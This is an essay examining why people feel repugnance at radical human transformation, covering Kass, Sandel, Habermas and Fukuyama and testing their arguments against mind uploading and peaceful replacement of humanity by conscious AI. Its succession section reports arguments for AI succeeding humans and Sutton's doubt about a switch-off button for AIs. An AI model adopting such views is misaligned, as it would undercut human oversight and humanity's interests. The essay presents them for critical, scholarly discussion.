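# Giftedness, species ethics and human nature: three attempts to give the reasons behind repugnance at radical transformation

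## Repugnance and the search for its reasons

Bioconservatism is the view that there are principled reasons, beyond safety and fairness, to refuse or restrict technologies that remake human beings. Its usual targets are cloning and the genetic design of children. Yet many people who share its conclusions feel a strong aversion to these technologies and cannot say exactly what is wrong with them. Repugnance, in this debate, means an aversion that people feel before they can state a reason for it, and often without ever finding one. It is popularly called the "yuck factor", and BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* reports that critics have ridiculed appeals to it as backward and irrational.

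An essay by Leon Kass had made repugnance a subject of dispute before three political thinkers tried, in the early 2000s, to supply the reasons behind it. They wrote mainly about genetic technology. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that people whom others had designed might not be able to see their lives as their own making. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that biotechnology could alter the human nature on which equal rights rest. The American political philosopher Michael Sandel argued in *The Case Against Perfection* (2004) that the wish to perfect our children and ourselves expresses a drive to mastery that overlooks how far human talents are gifts.

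### Kass on cloning

Kass trained as a physician and then as a biochemist. He was teaching at the University of Chicago when British scientists announced in early 1997 that they had cloned a sheep. They had put 277 adult nuclei into emptied egg cells and produced one live lamb, Dolly. President Clinton gave a national commission ninety days to report on the ethics of cloning human beings. Kass testified before it in March, and in June he published an expanded version of his testimony in *The New Republic*. A law review published a longer version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, in 1998.

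Kass begins by observing that people recoil from the mass production of look-alikes, from a woman giving birth to a genetic copy of herself or of her dead father, and from a child conceived as an exact replacement for one who has died. He is not surprised that they cannot say why. He explicitly grants that revulsion is not an argument, but he holds that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power ...".

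Kass supports this with a list of other acts. He thinks nobody can give an argument fully adequate to the horror of father-daughter incest, even when the daughter consents, or of sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape or murder. Yet in his view nobody finds the horror suspect for that reason. If anything, we distrust people who try to explain it away, for example by attributing the whole enormity of incest to the genetic risks of inbreeding. He puts human cloning in the same category, and says it repels people because they sense, immediately and without argument, a violation of things they rightly hold dear, not because it is strange or new.

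Some of Kass's examples support him better than others. Rape and murder have victims, and it isn't hard to say what is wrong with them. No argument can match the strength of the horror, but that is different from being unable to explain the wrong. *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a set of teaching notes from the College of Charleston, raises the question of whether we really can't explain why these things are wrong. Consensual incest and the mutilation of a corpse are better examples for Kass, because the ordinary explanations (harm, lack of consent) are weaker there while the horror remains. His remark about inbreeding is also a good one, since a father and daughter who could not conceive would run no genetic risk and would horrify people just the same, so genetic risk can't explain the horror.

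Kass asserts that cloning belongs on the list, but the list itself gives no reason to put it there. The comparison should not change the mind of someone who thinks cloning belongs with organ transplants and test-tube babies, which also disturbed people at first.

### Three claims in one

It is easy to read Kass as making a single claim about the authority of disgust. He makes at least three.

One of his claims is that widespread horror is prima facie evidence of "foulness and violation", meaning evidence that stands until something defeats it. In a 2013 interview, which the online archive Contemporary Thinkers excerpts, he said, "As pain is to the body so repugnance is to the soul." In a longer extract, in The Aquila Report's *The Meaning of the Gosnell Trial*, he calls repugnance a wake-up call that contains a "germ of insight". The comparison with pain is apt, but it also helps his critics.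 Pain usually means that something is wrong, but it is a poor guide to what, and people sometimes feel it in a healthy limb.

Kass also holds that people can partly state what horrifies them about cloning, even if they can never state all of it, and he spends much of the essay doing so. He argues that cloning would confuse the child's identity and kinship, turn begetting into manufacture, and give parents a despotic hold over a child who ought to have come into the world as "an unbidden surprise, a gift".

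Kass also writes that the burden of proof must fall "entirely" on anyone who would dismiss most people's repugnance as "mere timidity or superstition".

A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Even if repugnance is evidence, it may be weak evidence, which shifts the burden of argument only a little; shifting it "entirely" would take much stronger evidence. The claim about the burden can also stand without any trust in feelings. A reader commenting on the economics blog Econlib defended Kass by citing Friedrich Hayek, who thought that some traditions store up the results of ages of human experiment, so arguments against them should meet a high standard. And a repugnance can have a clear content without being evidence of any wrong. A man who recoils from a mixed marriage because he believes that the races should stay pure can easily state his reason, but it is a bad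 reason.

Kass places the burden of proof only on people who dismiss the repugnance as mere timidity or superstition. Someone who takes the feeling seriously, but thinks the good of a much-wanted child outweighs it, has not dismissed it and so far owes Kass no special proof.

### The record of past disgust

The standard objection is that repugnance has a terrible record. In a 2009 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan lists things that once revolted people and now mostly don't: vaccination, dissection, religious toleration, caesarean sections, interracial marriage, male nurses and Indian food. He calls perfect reliability a silly standard, but he thinks repugnance is "habitually unreliable". He names four conditions under which people should discount it: the thing is unfamiliar, it involves bodily fluids or the insides of the body, other people are egging them on, or they get used to it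 quickly. His example of the last is in vitro fertilisation, which is unpleasant to describe, but the unpleasantness vanishes at the sight of happy parents with a baby. He says human cloning meets all four conditions.

These conditions vary in value. The one about bodies is sound, since dissection disgusts people whether or not anything is wrong with it. The one about other people proves little, because people also encourage one another's horror of rape. Getting used to something is poor evidence that it was harmless, since people got used to slavery. Kass anticipated this point and quotes Raskolnikov, the murderer in *Crime and Punishment*, on how man gets used to everything, "the beast".

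The reader who had cited Hayek made a better complaint, that Caplan confuses physical squeamishness with the moral repugnance Kass was defending. This is fair for needles and colonoscopies but not for interracial marriage. Another commenter, Michael Giberson, pointed out that repugnance at interracial marriage was moral, and common enough to become part of many cultures and religious beliefs. The Charleston notes give nearly the same example, that some people still find it repugnant to kiss someone of another race. A columnist for Inside Higher Ed refers doubters to introductory anthropology and to the Greek historian Herodotus, who describes a people that ate their dead parents and cried out in horror at the Greek custom of burning them. Kass includes eating human flesh in his list of horrors that need no defence.

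Interracial marriage is the case that most weakens Kass's appeal to repugnance, because the people it revolted would have described their feeling just as he describes his. It came at once and without argument, it concerned descent and the family, and it seemed to them to defend something they rightfully held dear.

Kass already hedged against this objection in the 1997 magazine text. There Kass admits that people today calmly accept some things that were once found repugnant, adds "not always for the better", and confines the wisdom of repugnance to "crucial cases". Caplan calls this quite an admission, though Kass never said that all disgust is wise. The difficulty is knowing which cases are crucial. Strength of feeling does not identify them, because racists felt strong repugnance at mixed marriages. The number of people who share the feeling does not either, because for long periods many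 people shared that one. Nor does subject matter, because mixed marriages involve marriage and procreation, exactly the subjects Kass cares about. The remaining option is to explain what cloning violates and why mixed marriages violated nothing, which means giving reasons.

Even if Kass is right that a feeling can be wise before anyone has justified it, someone who wants to keep their repugnance has a reason to say what it is about. Otherwise, neither they nor anyone else can tell it apart from the prejudices it resembles.

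The search for reasons also has a practical motive. The political theorist Robert Geroux, writing in Commonweal, likens repugnance to the *daimon* of Socrates, the inner sign that only ever held him back and never proposed an action. A bare prohibition of this sort is little help to a legislator who has to decide whether a ban on cloning should also cover the genetic screening of embryos. Even *Kaebnick on Leon Kass's Humean Morality* (2008), a blog post that praises Kass for giving emotion a part in moral judgement, complains that he almost never develops his arguments clearly.

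### Articulation and tracking

An *articulation* of a feeling of repugnance is a statement of the reasons that the feeling is supposed to respond to. An articulation of the horror of incest therefore gives a reason against incest and also identifies some feature of incest as the one that sets off the horror. Repugnance *tracks* a feature when it arises because the feature is present and would not arise without it. Judging by the case of the infertile couple, horror at incest does not track the risk of inbreeding.

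An articulation can therefore fail in two ways. It may give a good reason that has nothing to do with the feeling, in which case it is a rationalisation. Or it may correctly identify what the feeling responds to, but that may be no reason at all, as with the man and his racial purity.

### The same task in three authors

Sandel, Habermas and Fukuyama all describe themselves as starting from a feeling that people have trouble explaining.

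Sandel begins with unease about genetic engineering. When science moves faster than moral understanding, he writes, "men and women struggle to articulate their unease", and the genomic revolution has brought on "a kind of moral vertigo". People in liberal societies first turn to the language of autonomy, fairness and individual rights, which he thinks is inadequate for the hardest questions. He tests the unease by removing the familiar objections and seeing whether it remains. Suppose cloning were as safe as ordinary conception, or gene therapy for stronger muscles were no riskier than weight training and available to everyone. Sandel expects readers would still find an athlete who lifts cars unsettling. He asks whether such a spectacle is merely too bizarre to contemplate or whether the unease points to something of ethical significance. He does not assume that we are right to be troubled,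 and asks on what grounds we would be.

Habermas is more guarded. He concedes on page 20 that it may be hard to back up alarmed reactions with compelling moral reasons, meaning secular reasons that citizens of different faiths and outlooks could all accept. He calls his essay an attempt to make a "rather mixed-up set of intuitions" more transparent, and he doubts that he has got even halfway. On page 25 he reports sceptics' recommendation that people look into the "archaic remnants" of emotion behind their revulsion at cloned human beings, or at chimeras, organisms that combine material from different species. He immediately adds another reading, in which the resistance defends an understanding of ourselves that modern people need if they are to treat one another as autonomous. Quoted without this second reading, the line about "archaic remnants" looks like his own opinion.

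Habermas thinks that what people express about the use of embryos in research is "disgust at something obscene rather than moral indignation proper" (p. 39). He compares this feeling to the vertigo we feel when ground we had believed solid begins to slip, and he takes revulsion at chimeras as a symptom of it. His contrast between disgust and indignation rests on his distinction between ethical and moral questions. Moral questions concern the just way of living together, and they have answers in the equal interest of all. Ethical questions concern who we are and want to be. Indignation responds to a wrong that someone has done to someone, while disgust and vertigo, if he is right, respond to a threat to our sense of what a human being is, and there may be no victim. This sets him apart from Kass, who speaks of foulness and violation. It also means that an account of the reasons for disgust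 in Habermas's style cannot consist of a list of injured parties.

In the opening chapter of *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama approaches repugnance through Huxley's *Brave New World*. He says it is easy to see what is wrong with the world of Orwell's *1984*, where the state tortures a man with rats, but in Huxley's novel "the evil is not so obvious because no one is hurt". Huxley's state breeds people in castes and keeps them content with a drug; disease and loneliness are gone and everyone gets what they want. Generations of American pupils have had to write essays on what is wrong with this world, and according to Fukuyama, those who get good marks say that Huxley's people are healthy and happy but no longer human. He quotes Kass to the same effect. He then asks what is so important about being human in the traditional way, given that evolution produced that way by accident and may well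 change it.

The same unease returns on page 101, now about real technology. Fukuyama writes that the deepest fear people express is of losing "some essential quality" that has always underpinned our sense of who we are, rather than a utilitarian fear about costs and side effects. We might even lose it without noticing. Caplan takes quick adjustment to a new technology as a sign that the repugnance was foolish, but for Fukuyama that adjustment could be the thing to fear. The fact that people adjust does not settle which of them is right, so Fukuyama, like Kass, needs to explain what the lost quality would be.

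### Three tests

A good articulation has to do more than sound profound. It is useful to ask three things of it.

An articulation has *fit* when it applies where the repugnance arises and not elsewhere. Suppose a commuter can't bear strangers clipping their nails on the train and says it is unhygienic. Yet he minds just as much when they catch every clipping in a bag, and he doesn't mind holding a handrail that is much dirtier. His reason fails to cover a case that repels him and covers one that doesn't. Fit is observable evidence of tracking but doesn't prove it, since a feature can be present wherever the repugnance is and still not cause it.

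A reason has *independent force* if it can move someone who does not feel the repugnance. A cook who is disgusted by a chopping board because it has had raw chicken on it can tell an unbothered colleague about salmonella, and the colleague ought to wash the board. If the same cook can't stand the slime of okra, he has no comparable reason to offer. The safety argument against cloning has plenty of independent force but fits the repugnance badly, as Sandel's thought experiment is meant to show. Racial purity may have fitted the old horror of mixed marriages well enough, but it had no force for anyone who did not already share that horror.

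*Reach* is about whether an articulation applies beyond enhancement, the technical improvement of healthy human traits, which was the main concern of Sandel, Habermas and Fukuyama. Suppose parents tell a boy not to open his sister's letters. If their reason is that her correspondence is private, it also covers her text messages, although nobody had those in mind, but it doesn't if they only dislike torn envelopes. Similarly, an objection to designing children may or may not apply to an adult who has her own brain reproduced in a computer, or to a future in which conscious machines peacefully take humanity's place. An articulation that doesn't cover such cases could still be right about enhancement, but it would give no reason for any repugnance at them.

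## The cases to be tested: enhancement, uploading and succession by AI

How far an objection to designing children also applies to uploading or succession by AI depends on the details of the case. An adult who has her brain reproduced in a computer has agreed to it, which an embryo can't do. Machines built to be kind also differ from machines that merely turned out kind. Five named cases help to make such differences clear.

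In *the embryo case*, an example of ordinary enhancement, two parents have a doctor edit an embryo's genes so that their child will be more intelligent. The procedure is safe and other parents can afford it, so the usual worries about risk and fairness don't arise. It matters that the parents edit an embryo they already have, because picking the most promising of ten would mean choosing which child to have without altering that child.

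Two cases involve uploading, which means reproducing the functional organisation of a particular human brain in a computer, so that the mind supposedly continues there. In *the gradual upload*, a healthy adult chooses to have her neurons replaced one by one with electronic parts that do the same job. The replacement takes months, during which she keeps working and seeing her friends, and at the end none of her original brain is left. In *the copy upload*, she instead chooses a scan that destroys her brain, and a computer then runs a reconstruction of it.

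The other two are cases of AI succession, a future in which artificial minds take humanity's place. In *the designed succession*, people freely have fewer and fewer children, and the last humans die of old age. Their successors are conscious AIs that engineers have built to live better lives than humans do. In *the undesigned succession*, humanity ends in the same way and the AIs' lives are just as good, but nobody chose the AIs' character. It resulted from training, in which data and feedback shape a system's behaviour, and from competition among the systems and the firms that make them.

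### Why nobody is killed and the successors are conscious

None of the five cases includes a violent takeover, though much of the fear of AI is fear of one. Killing is wrong on ordinary grounds, and even a man who sees nothing wrong with cloning or designer babies objects to being murdered by a machine. If the successors took power by force, people would have good reason to be horrified, but we would learn nothing from their horror about giftedness, species ethics or human nature. Sandel imagined safe cloning for a similar purpose.

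The successors are assumed to be conscious. If they had no experiences, it would again be too easy to object to them, because humanity would have been replaced by a world in which nothing mattered to anyone. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?*, makes consciousness one of his conditions for accepting AIs as successors, and would also like them to be distinct individuals with some art and curiosity. He points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, that existing AIs have nothing like these, and that minds built by deep learning may not need them. The assumption is therefore a way to set aside one reason for repugnance and look for others, not a forecast.

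### Whether the upload is conscious, and whether it is her

It is harder to grant that an upload is also the same person as the original, because philosophers disagree about what that would take. David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides the question of survival into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

Biological theorists hold that only living systems can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation, so a computer with the right organisation would be conscious too. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody has any idea how silicon could be conscious, but says the same is true of neurons, and he knows of no principled difference between the two.

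Chalmers's main argument uses a gradual upload in which each electronic part exactly reproduces the inputs and outputs of the neuron it replaces. The patient will then behave just as she would have without the operation, and if she used to say she was conscious, she will still say so. Her consciousness must either vanish at one replacement, fade over many, or stay. If it vanished at one replacement, a surgeon could divide that step into smaller ones and look for the one that removed it, until a single neuron or a piece of one made the difference between a full mind and none. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely. If it faded, at some stage she would, for example, have lost her hearing or see only in black and white, while insisting that nothing had changed. He also finds it implausible that she would be so deeply out of touch with her own experience. He concludes that her consciousness most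 probably stays throughout, and that a complete upload would be conscious as well.

The argument works only if perfect replacement parts are possible, which Chalmers assumes. If a neuron does something that no computer can calculate, no program will duplicate it. A biological theorist could also resist the step about fading. By hypothesis, the electronic parts produce the same words whether or not any experience accompanies them, so the patient's insistence that nothing has changed isn't much evidence. Chalmers replies that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains, doubting their consciousness will seem like doubting the consciousness of another ethnic group. He may well be right about what people would come to believe, but they could all be mistaken.

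Even if the upload is conscious, it could be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead, so two beings can have the same organisation without being the same person. He uses "optimistic" for the view that the upload is the same person as the original and "pessimistic" for the view that it isn't. On the pessimistic view, the woman in the copy upload case dies and something like a digital twin takes over her life.

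The pessimist can argue from a scan that does no damage. Suppose a computer runs an upload of Dave while Dave walks out of the clinic. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the upload DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave, with Dave's friends and possessions, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original brain survives, the pessimist argues, destroying that brain shouldn't make him Dave, because it changes nothing inside the computer.

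An optimist can reply in two ways. The first is to hold that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to him, so that DigiDave is Dave only when BioDave doesn't exist. But then my survival depends on what happens to somebody else. The second is to insist that DigiDave is Dave even when both exist. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and the two can sit in different rooms and disagree, so it is hard to see how both could be one man. The underlying dispute is about what makes anyone the same person from one year to the next. Uploading will look like death if the answer is the survival of a brain or an organism, but it may preserve the person if the answer is continuity of memory and other mental states. Chalmers is more sympathetic to the psychological answer and leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before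 undergoing it.

Many people who would refuse the copy upload feel better about the gradual one. They think that a person survives the loss of one neuron, and then of the next, and there seems to be no point at which she stops being herself. This doesn't prove that she survives the whole process, since small changes can add up to a large one. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the preference has no good basis and that the two procedures are equivalent with respect to identity. They mean this as a defence of scanning, but a pessimist can accept the equivalence and reject both procedures. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading a mind is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, so that a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. The leading theories of personal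 identity take a mind to be a particular concrete thing. Chalmers does too, so Goldwater considers Chalmers's argument unsound.

If the pessimist is right, the woman in the copy upload has killed herself without meaning to, and people's repugnance at uploading may just be repugnance at her death. Anyone looking for an objection to uploading as such should therefore assume, at least for a while, that she survives.

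### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller defends designed succession in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, emotion, relationships, creativity and whatever free will we have. He also assumes that leaving out our defects will be comparatively easy. Evolution shaped human beings to survive and reproduce rather than to flourish, so we age, want things we can't have, act against our own interests and treat each other cruelly. Shiller sees no reason to pass these defects on to our successors.

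His moral premise has to accommodate the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit discusses in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a government uses up its country's resources for a few comfortable decades. The policy affects where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after a century or two nobody in the country would have existed under a thriftier policy. These later people have hard lives, but lives worth living. They can't say the policy left them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Yet most of us think the government did wrong. If we're right, the wrong can't be that it made a particular person's life worse than it would otherwise have been.

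Shiller responds with two principles that apply whether or not our actions change who comes to exist. Under the *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*, we should not improve our own well-being if doing so harms future generations far more than it benefits us. Under the *Future Beneficence Principle*, we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations where we can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice. He expects most readers to accept the nonmaleficence principle already. It would be wrong to keep heating the planet for profit and excuse ourselves by saying that the victims will owe us their existence.

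Shiller then argues that it is hard to accept nonmaleficence alone. One might object that a polluter makes the future worse, while a person who refuses to make sacrifices merely allows it to be less good than it could be. Shiller distrusts this distinction between doing and allowing. He suspects that its appeal comes from the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it, and neither of his principles refers to intentions. Another objection is that we mustn't lower other people's well-being but needn't raise it. The non-identity problem helps Shiller answer this. If our choice determines who will exist, we don't lower or raise anyone's well-being. We get either one population with good lives or a different population with better ones. A rule against lowering well-being can then only forbid choosing the lower level, which we do whenever we decline the higher one.

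He also argues that a policy's benefits must have some weight. Almost any policy that matters to the distant future will do some harm along with the good, and if only the harm counted, we could hardly adopt any policy.

This last argument doesn't show that benefits matter as much as harms. Shiller doesn't strictly need it to, because he only asks for sacrifices that are small compared with the gain. But whether the sacrifice is small depends largely on what counts as a loss. Shiller considers how the last generations would feel, and says they need not despair, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. Someone who values humanity's continued existence for its own sake will think he has left out most of the loss.

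Shiller derives the Artificial Replacement Thesis from the two assumptions and the principle. The thesis is that once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them. It extends the reasoning behind the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of Procreative Beneficence, under which parents should select, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. Shiller thinks the same reasoning favours artificial progeny, and that it is morally irrelevant that they are made of silicon and don't come out of our bodies. He prefers his own principle to Savulescu's because the benefits would go to every later generation as well as the next one. In a footnote he says it is about equally plausible that we should also replace all animal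 life on Earth.

He says that replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", though he allows that we may do nothing wrong if we never replace ourselves. He rules out force and suicide, since each generation could be smaller than the one before. He does not say that anyone should stop people from having natural children.

One objection is that imperfection is good for us. People value what they achieve against obstacles, and a life in which everything came easily might be happy but rather pointless. Shiller grants much of this, but thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. We don't act as though it had. Nobody feels lucky to be prone to cancer, or teaches their children to handle money badly so that they will value solvency more. And if a good life does require failure, designers could make creatures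 that die, or that look for love and mostly fail to find it because of their own insecurities. An obstacle that somebody put in your way for your own good may be worth less than one that was simply there. Shiller raises that possibility, but thinks it would help his opponents only if our lives were already close to ideal or if designers were less able than evolution to supply useful imperfections.

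Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead, perhaps starting with something like the embryo case. He answers that building good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and land. To the argument that keeping humans adds variety, he replies that artificial creatures could differ from each other more than we do, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

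Only the designed succession follows this argument closely, because Shiller's confidence that the successors would live well depends on someone choosing their traits. If training and competition shaped their character instead, their lives might happen to be excellent, as the case stipulates, but nobody would have had much reason to expect it.

Shiller expects people to be repelled by his thesis and attributes this to attachment to our own species, which he thinks also shows in how little we care about other animals. He compares this attachment with bias in favour of one's own sex or race and asks readers to put it aside. On his account, the repugnance is a response to a real fact, that the successors aren't human, but this fact gives no one a reason to keep humanity going. The comparison alone doesn't prove this, because some attachments, such as that of parents to their own children, don't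 look like prejudices. Shiller acknowledges that opponents could read the whole paper as a *reductio*, a demonstration that one of its assumptions must be false because the conclusion is unacceptable. They could deny that we can make conscious machines or know that we have, deny that we owe much to future generations, or find something irreplaceable in us. He considers naturalness for that role and dismisses it as ad hoc. Arguments from giftedness, species ethics and human nature are all, in part, attempts to give a better answer.

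### Artificial heirs for an uninhabitable Earth

The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça are more cautious than Shiller, who wants humanity to make way. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), they suggest preparing silicon successors in case Earth becomes uninhabitable for all carbon-based life. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), a reply to a critic, they explain that programmers would give an AI system as much knowledge as possible and the behavioural dispositions we think best in human beings, leaving out some of our selfishness and aggression. They don't propose uploads, which they consider difficult to achieve. The successors might not be conscious, but they could still preserve a record of what human beings valued and perhaps find a way to bring consciousness back, either in machines or by replicating the natural processes that produced it on Earth.

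Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, calls this a kind of insurance policy and worries that people who adopt it would accept extinction too quickly. It might be better to work on preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe were a hostile superintelligence, it might well prevent the heirs from being created, and an AI strong enough to protect them could presumably have protected us. Erler grants that making no provision for the worst would be irresponsible.

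His deeper objection is about consciousness. If personal identity consists in chains of memory, belief and desire, and if beliefs and desires don't require experience, people might even survive as unconscious machines. Erler thinks few of us would want extra years as sleepwalkers, even if we produced brilliant novels or played superb chess without being aware of it. He likewise doubts that a world of ever-improving systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would have much value if nothing in it were conscious. This objection would not apply to conscious heirs. If they also continued our own lives, he says, human extinction would be benign, because the members of the species would survive it. He therefore thinks the proposal makes more sense as a case for building conscious AI.

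Walter Glannon raised doubts in a commentary. As Lavazza and Vilaça report them, he asked whether creating such beings could produce value at all, and whether successors that reliably made the right choices would lack the "freedom to fall" and so not really be superior to fallible humans. They answer that even non-sentient heirs would have instrumental value, as witnesses to what people did and as a means of restarting conscious life. They also expect the heirs to be fallible, since they would need some freedom of behaviour to cope with an unpredictable environment. They agree with Glannon that machine learning can't guarantee successors much better than us, because it would learn from human standards. They are less convincing when they try to show that the heirs would be like us, citing an experiment in which ChatGPT-4's answers to a personality questionnaire and its behaviour in tests of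 trust and cooperation resembled those of randomly sampled people. This shows that the system can behave as people do, but it doesn't answer Glannon's question about value.

Lavazza and Vilaça, in their response to Erler, deny that they accept extinction quickly. They would try to prevent it while also preparing heirs, and they expressly reject hastening our end because we are imperfect, an idea close to what Shiller recommends. In their scenario, unlike the two successions, nobody gives up having grandchildren to make room for the heirs, since Earth could not support the grandchildren anyway. Someone who is appalled by the designed succession but rather moved by the thought of artificial heirs on a dead planet is probably reacting to the displacement of humans rather than to artificial minds as such.

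### Who argues for succession in public

Erler traces the idea of desirable artificial successors to Hans Moravec (1988) and Marvin Minsky (1994). It now has organised supporters. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, runs meetings about what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes one of these meetings, an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. According to Samuel, Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. Faggella also hosts a podcast, The Trajectory, with at least twenty "Worthy Successor" interviews.

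Some supporters of succession are prominent in the field. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview (excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*), Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked if he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered that he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA. That answer goes well beyond supporting a peaceful succession. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduces the post and notes that many people took it as an endorsement of replacement.

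The economist Robin Hanson makes an argument that would cover the undesigned succession, since it doesn't require anyone to have designed the AIs. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he holds that AIs are literally our descendants, because in the general theory of Darwinian selection a descendant is any later thing that inherits features from an earlier one and tends to pass them on. AIs are inheriting our culture, and Hanson thinks DNA was only ever a temporary way of encoding what people pass down. Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, so he thinks we should indulge AIs. But he gives little argument for moving from what selection favours to what we should cherish, and by his definition a pebble that you kick into other pebbles also has descendants. A commenter on the post replied that people care about particular human beings and about humanity, and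 rarely about descendants as such.

Shapiro (2026), who used to support succession by AI, describes its supporters in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* as a growing but still small chorus. A larger group has related hopes. Torres (2026) points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by AI but still want posthumans to supersede our biological species. They want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, for instance through uploading. Others expect humans to survive under the rule of a benevolent AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who thinks that nothing else is possible after superintelligence. He wouldn't have chosen this outcome, but he prefers it to everyone dying.

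## Giftedness: Sandel's argument against the drive to mastery

Sandel thinks the parents in the embryo case have gone wrong, even though they mean well and the edit is safe and will make their daughter more intelligent. In his view, their attitude towards her and the world is at fault, and would be even if she never suffered from it. He made this argument in his 2004 essay and expanded it into a book with the same title in 2007.

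### Why autonomy, fairness and effort don't explain the unease

Sandel argues that a loss of freedom can't be the only trouble with parents designing a child, even if parents who pay for a talent for music will expect her to play. He gives two reasons. First, no child chooses her own genes, so the alternative to a designing parent is a genetic lottery, which leaves her no freer. Second, a worry about children's autonomy can't explain why people also hesitate over adults who enhance themselves. The second reason is better, because someone can accept that no child chooses her genes and still mind that another person chose them for her. Habermas's objection to genetic design starts from that concern.

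Fairness is the usual complaint about enhanced athletes. But some athletes have always had better genes than others, and nobody thinks this makes a race unfair. At a Washington debate, transcribed in Pew Research Center's *The Pursuit of Perfection*, the molecular biologist Lee Silver gave the example of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, whose heart, he said, was 30 per cent larger than average. (Armstrong later admitted to doping, so he was an unlucky choice.)

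Sandel treats height in the same way. Human growth hormone makes healthy short children taller, but if every parent bought it, no child would be taller relative to the others and the parents would be poorer. The state could address the unfairness by subsidising the hormone for poor families and using a tax on those who buy extra height to compensate everyone else. Sandel thinks we would still have to ask whether we want a society in which parents feel compelled to spend a fortune to make healthy children a few inches taller.

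Sandel's clearest example is a Virginia clinic that sorted sperm so that parents could choose a child's sex before conception, without discarding embryos. The clinic accepted only couples who already had children and wanted one of the sex they had fewer of, and most chose girls. Sandel still finds the practice troubling. He is trying to explain that unease, so his argument has nothing to explain for a reader who does not share it.

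Others think enhancement is bad because it diminishes the role of effort. When a batter hits seventy home runs on steroids, our admiration shifts "from the player to his pharmacist". Sandel sees some merit in this objection but thinks it rests on a misunderstanding of sport. He points out that we admire both Pete Rose, a baseball player who had no great natural gifts and excelled through grit, and Joe DiMaggio, who made the game look effortless. Nobody believes that a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves a bigger contract. Sport honours excellence, which consists partly of natural talent that no athlete has earned. On this view, genetic enhancement is an extreme form of striving rather than a way to avoid it.

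This is a good account of why we admire DiMaggio, but it doesn't show what is wrong with an athlete whose parents edited his genes before birth, since he didn't earn his talent either.

### The argument in steps

Sandel fears that enhancement reflects too much agency. He calls this *hyperagency*, an aspiration to remake nature, including human nature, to serve our purposes and satisfy our desires. Someone who objected to the loss of effort would have the opposite worry, that enhancement makes people less like agents and more like machines.

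1. Our talents and powers are not wholly our own doing, nor fully ours. Sandel calls this fact giftedness.
2. It is good for people to appreciate giftedness.
3. Enhancement, whether of ourselves or of our children, expresses a drive to mastery and strengthens it.
4. As that drive grows stronger, people appreciate giftedness less.
5. People who stop appreciating giftedness lose humility, hold themselves and one another responsible for too much, and feel less solidarity with the unlucky.
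6. There is therefore something wrong with enhancement even when it is safe, fairly distributed and freely chosen.

Everyone agrees that we don't make our own talents from nothing. In *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2011), who defends Sandel, adds that this would remain true however good the technology became, because it takes talent to create talent. But he admits that nothing follows directly from this about what we may do with our talents. A woman who inherits timber didn't make it, but she may still build a table from it. Sandel therefore needs his claims about attitudes, which are mostly predictions about how people will come to think and feel. He supports them with examples but no systematic evidence.

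John Danaher, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, clarifies that Sandel and Hauskeller worry that enhancement will lead us to believe we are hyperagents. They needn't claim that it will actually turn us into them, so the objection that gene editing will never give parents much control doesn't answer their worry. But if the danger is a false belief, one could also fight it by telling people how little they control.

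### Parents who want too much

Sandel's best material is about parenthood. We choose our friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but we take our children as they come. Sandel calls this "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrows from the theologian William F. May. The unbidden is whatever comes to us without our asking for it or arranging it.

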